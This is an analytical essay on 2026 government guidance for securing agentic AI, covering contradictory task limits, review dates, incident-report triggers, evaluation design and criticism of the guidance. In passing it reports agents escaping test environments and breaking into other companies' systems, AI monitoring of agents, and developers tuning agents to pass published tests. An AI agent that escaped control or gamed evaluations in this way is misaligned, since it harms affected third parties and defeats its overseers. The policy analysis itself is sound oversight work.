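In the introduction to the May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, they advised deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks can follow. Suppose a bank has let an agent book meeting rooms for six months and now wants it to handle customers' complaints. That would be consistent with the advice in the conclusion but would exceed the limit in the introduction.

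Others mostly treated the limit as a starting point. The law firm Osborne Clarke told clients in its *Regulatory Outlook* that the guidance advised a gradual approach, starting with discrete low-risk tasks. The NCSC, one of the guidance's six authors, also used this milder version in its own summary, telling organisations to start small, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

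Much of the May document makes sense only on the milder reading. The agencies recommend human approval for "high stakes actions" and separate domains for high-risk agents, which would be unnecessary if every agent did low-risk work. Their hypothetical cases include agents that approve purchases, look up customers' accounts and update the software on a company's devices. In each case the problem is excessive access or poor checks, and the agencies recommend better controls rather than removing the agent.

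The agencies could defend both sentences as advice for two groups of readers. Health agencies similarly advise people not to inject drugs and tell those who do to use clean needles. That works because they say openly that the second message is for people who won't follow the first. The six agencies never said they were addressing two groups, and a firm's lawyer and its engineers could each quote the sentence they preferred.

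The word "only" also makes the recommendation strong, although the evidence for it is weak. The agencies wrote that gaps in current testing make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. GRADE's exception for possible catastrophes wouldn't cover an agent that reads a sales team's email, because the email is sensitive but hardly dangerous.

#### How far practice had already moved

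The agencies open the May guidance by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". They therefore knew when they published it that some organisations were already beyond the limit. The limit could still be right, just as health advice can be good even when many people aren't following it. But if the agencies wanted those organisations to pull their agents back, they should have told them to, and explained how to do it without disrupting the services that depended on the agents.

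Nobody seems to have counted the organisations that had gone past the limit. Cunningham (2026), of the security company Darktrace, wrote the day after the NCSC's August post that organisations were putting agents into production before standards and controls were settled. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) had reported in May that many companies and government agencies were delaying adoption because agents were hard to control. Darktrace sells security products and the institute wants faster adoption, so each had a reason to emphasise what it did. Both could be right if some organisations rushed ahead while others waited.

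Official advice had changed by August, 111 days after the May guidance. Turner reports that the NCSC discussed agents that have access to production environments and make decisions with little or no human intervention, and recommended oversight and technical controls for higher-risk uses. This advice is useful to a firm that has already exceeded the May limit, but it is hard to reconcile with the sentence containing "only", which the NCSC had co-written. In November the Australian centre described its new publication as a complement to the May guidance, so the limit presumably still applies there.

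The agencies could have removed the confusion with one revised sentence in August, such as "In May we advised using agents only for low-risk tasks; we now accept higher-risk uses if you have these controls." Or they could have confirmed the low-risk limit and told firms exceeding it to cut back. Either version would have let a firm with offices in London and Sydney follow one policy.

### "Until" and "eventually"

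In May, the six agencies advised organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". They didn't define maturity, and the three things could mature years apart. After October, a company selling agents could have cited ten practices from three US bodies as proof that security practices had matured, and a sceptical auditor could have replied that those bodies called the approaches "emerging". The May text has no criteria for deciding who is right.

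The agencies had most of what they needed to define a test for relaxing their limits on agents' tasks. They complained that evaluation results may shift with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. An agency could turn those complaints into a condition, for example by relaxing the limit on an agent's tasks once two independent laboratories had tested that agent on differently worded versions of the same tasks and found failure rates less than two percentage points apart.

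Laboratories can fail to meet that condition by chance if they run too few trials. If the agent's true failure rate is 5% and each laboratory runs 200 trials, their results will differ by at least two percentage points about 40% of the time. With 2,000 trials each, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The agency would also have to set a maximum failure rate, because the condition only requires the laboratories to agree. They can also agree on the results of a test that has little to do with real use.

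The agencies attached "until" to the advice to assume that software may behave unexpectedly, when they should have attached it to the limit on tasks. Organisations should probably always make that assumption about complicated software, and it costs them little. The limit costs them money, and it has no end condition of its own.

According to Infosecurity Magazine and others, the NCSC's August post warned readers that formal guidance would "eventually" supersede it but gave no date. By 5 December the post was 107 days old, and readers couldn't tell whether the replacement was late, nearly ready or still a year off.

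According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advised organisations to reassess regularly whether their agents' autonomy still suited their appetite for risk. The agency has not set a deadline for reviewing its own advice.

The NCSC has a reasonable excuse for not giving a publication date for the formal guidance, because it can't control the timetable of the partners it is writing with. It could still commit to a review date without them, by adding a line to the August post promising to review that post by 20 February 2027, whether or not the formal guidance is ready.

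### Criticism, and what the agencies can say in reply

In an opinion article published on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices leave victims of runaway agents dangerously exposed.

The three US bodies devote practice 8 to "Coordinate with Affected Parties", and under practice 2 they recommend that developers set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents. But a developer decides whether to open such a channel, and a victim can use it only after working out whose agent caused the damage. The August advice helps a little with the second problem, because the NCSC encouraged organisations to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute.

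The criticism is stronger when it concerns the audience. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote that they intended the practices to help "the frontier SI industry" prevent, prepare for and respond to incidents. A company that finds an unknown agent in its systems needs different advice, such as which records to keep, whom to call and what to ask the developer for. The agencies could publish a two-page version for those companies, but because the practices are voluntary, it could not oblige a developer to answer.

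Another complaint, from a specialist named Swift quoted in Information Security Buzz, is that the NCSC's blog post on the May guidance listed "legacy security best practices" instead of practices specific to agents. Swift thought that people who build agents often fail to treat a language model's output as suspiciously as they would treat input from a stranger.

This criticism is fairer to the NCSC's short post than to the full guidance, which includes agent-specific advice such as checking for drift in an agent's goals. The six agencies also defended the general approach, arguing that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should manage them within established security frameworks. Old practices have also lasted through several generations of technology, so an agency that can't promise frequent updates is wise to rely on them, provided it marks where agents need something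 new.

Johnson describes two disputes about who should check developers' work. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why they don't use established security firms. The October paper recommends independent external auditors. This partly answers the critics, but the paper doesn't explain how developers should judge an auditor's competence.

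The guidance also cautions developers against relying solely on AI systems to monitor the agents they test. Earlier that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that companies relied on AI almost entirely for this because people couldn't get through the volume of data. The advice may well be right, and other experts told CyberScoop, the security news site, that a mixture of human oversight, technical controls and AI works best. But following it would take human attention that companies say they can't supply. The agencies could test how large a sample of the records a person needs to read to make a worthwhile improvement in safety.

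### How far the comparison with public health holds

Most lessons about provisional advice come from health agencies, whose situation differs from that of AI agencies in several ways. Some of these lessons apply to AI almost unchanged, but others need to be revised.

Health agencies address everyone, but mainly firms read guidance on AI agents. The trust experiments tested members of the public, so their results are a poor guide to how firms will respond. Labels should still work well, because firms employ people who can use them. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) shows how the August advice reached smaller firms. Heaton, who works for a technology adviser in Sheffield, turned the NCSC's post into a checklist and a set of questions for suppliers within a week. The article describes the guidance as interim, but its title calls it "rules". If the NCSC had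 rated each recommendation, Heaton could have passed on those ratings too.

Firms also differ from patients in who bears the harm. Someone who refuses a mask may infect others but also runs some personal risk, while a developer whose test agent breaks into another company's systems may suffer little more than embarrassment. Better labels can't fix that, because the developer already understands the advice but has too little reason to follow it. The lesson about collecting adoption figures matters most in these cases, since legislators will need them if voluntary advice fails.

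The firms that receive the advice also hold much of the evidence. Drug companies also run many of the trials of their own products, but a medicines regulator can refuse approval until it sees the data. AI safety bodies mostly lack that power. Johnson reports that many researchers at the AI companies thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. If so, the known cases are a small and possibly unrepresentative fraction.

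Living guidance on agents therefore depends heavily on incident reports, and a trigger based on them needs careful wording. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur each quarter and the share developers report rises from 2% to 10%. The count would go from 20 to 100 even though agents were no more dangerous, so a trigger based on the number of reports would go off because developers had become more honest. A trigger based on a new kind of failure would be much less sensitive to reporting habits.

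Firms supply opinions as well as evidence. Before the October practices, the US government asked the public about security for AI agents, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, summarizes the answers. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common request was that NIST extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon and Microsoft both wanted this, and the October practices did build on existing frameworks. CSET, a university research centre, asked for the same thing, and the six cyber agencies reached a similar view, so the outcome doesn't show that the companies influenced the practices. But because the responses are public, outsiders can at least compare the companies' requests with the practices. The health agencies' rule that panel members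 declare their interests still applies here, and an AI agency should extend it to everyone who supplies evidence.

AI systems also change while people study them. Viruses do too, as Delta and Omicron showed, but the British RECOVERY trial could combine results from about 4,700 patients because the drug stayed the same and the disease changed little over the weeks the results covered. An agency that tests a barrier in January and again in April may be testing two different agents. If the older one gets through in 3 of 200 runs (1.5%) and the newer one in 12 of 200 (6%), the combined rate of 3.75% is a poor estimate for either agent.

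Adding up similar studies, the usual way to build certainty, therefore works badly for AI agents. Rating the evidence still works, but certainty may fall as new agents replace the tested ones, even if nobody finds a mistake. This makes review-by dates, triggers and durable wording more important than they were in medicine.

Developers, unlike a virus, can deliberately adapt to the advice by tuning their products to it. The six agencies warned in May that designers optimise agents to do well on key tests. This complicates the lesson that an issuer should publish its triggers in advance. If the agency publishes the tasks behind its trigger of five escapes in 200 runs, a developer can train an agent on those tasks until the agent passes.

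The agency can still publish the threshold and the kind of test while keeping some of the tasks secret. If an agent fails 2 of 200 runs on published tasks and 20 of 200 on hidden tasks of the same difficulty, the agency should rely on the second figure and ask the developer about the gap. Tuning an agent to the guidance does harm when the test is only a proxy for safety, but it helps when the recommended change itself makes the agent safer, such as a redesign that lets operators halt it in a second.

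The issuer may also want the industry to succeed. CAISSI has a duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and the NCSC said alongside its August warnings that agents could bring large gains in productivity. Health agencies have mixed motives too, as the early American advice against masks showed. The same lesson applies to AI, and an agency that softens a recommendation to save the industry money should say so next to it.

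Another test is whether an agency ever recommends something its industry would rather avoid. The October practices partly pass, since they include notifying the government, sharing information publicly and shutting down undesired activity, all of which may embarrass or delay a developer. But they are all voluntary, so outsiders will learn more from how many developers adopt them than from the list itself.
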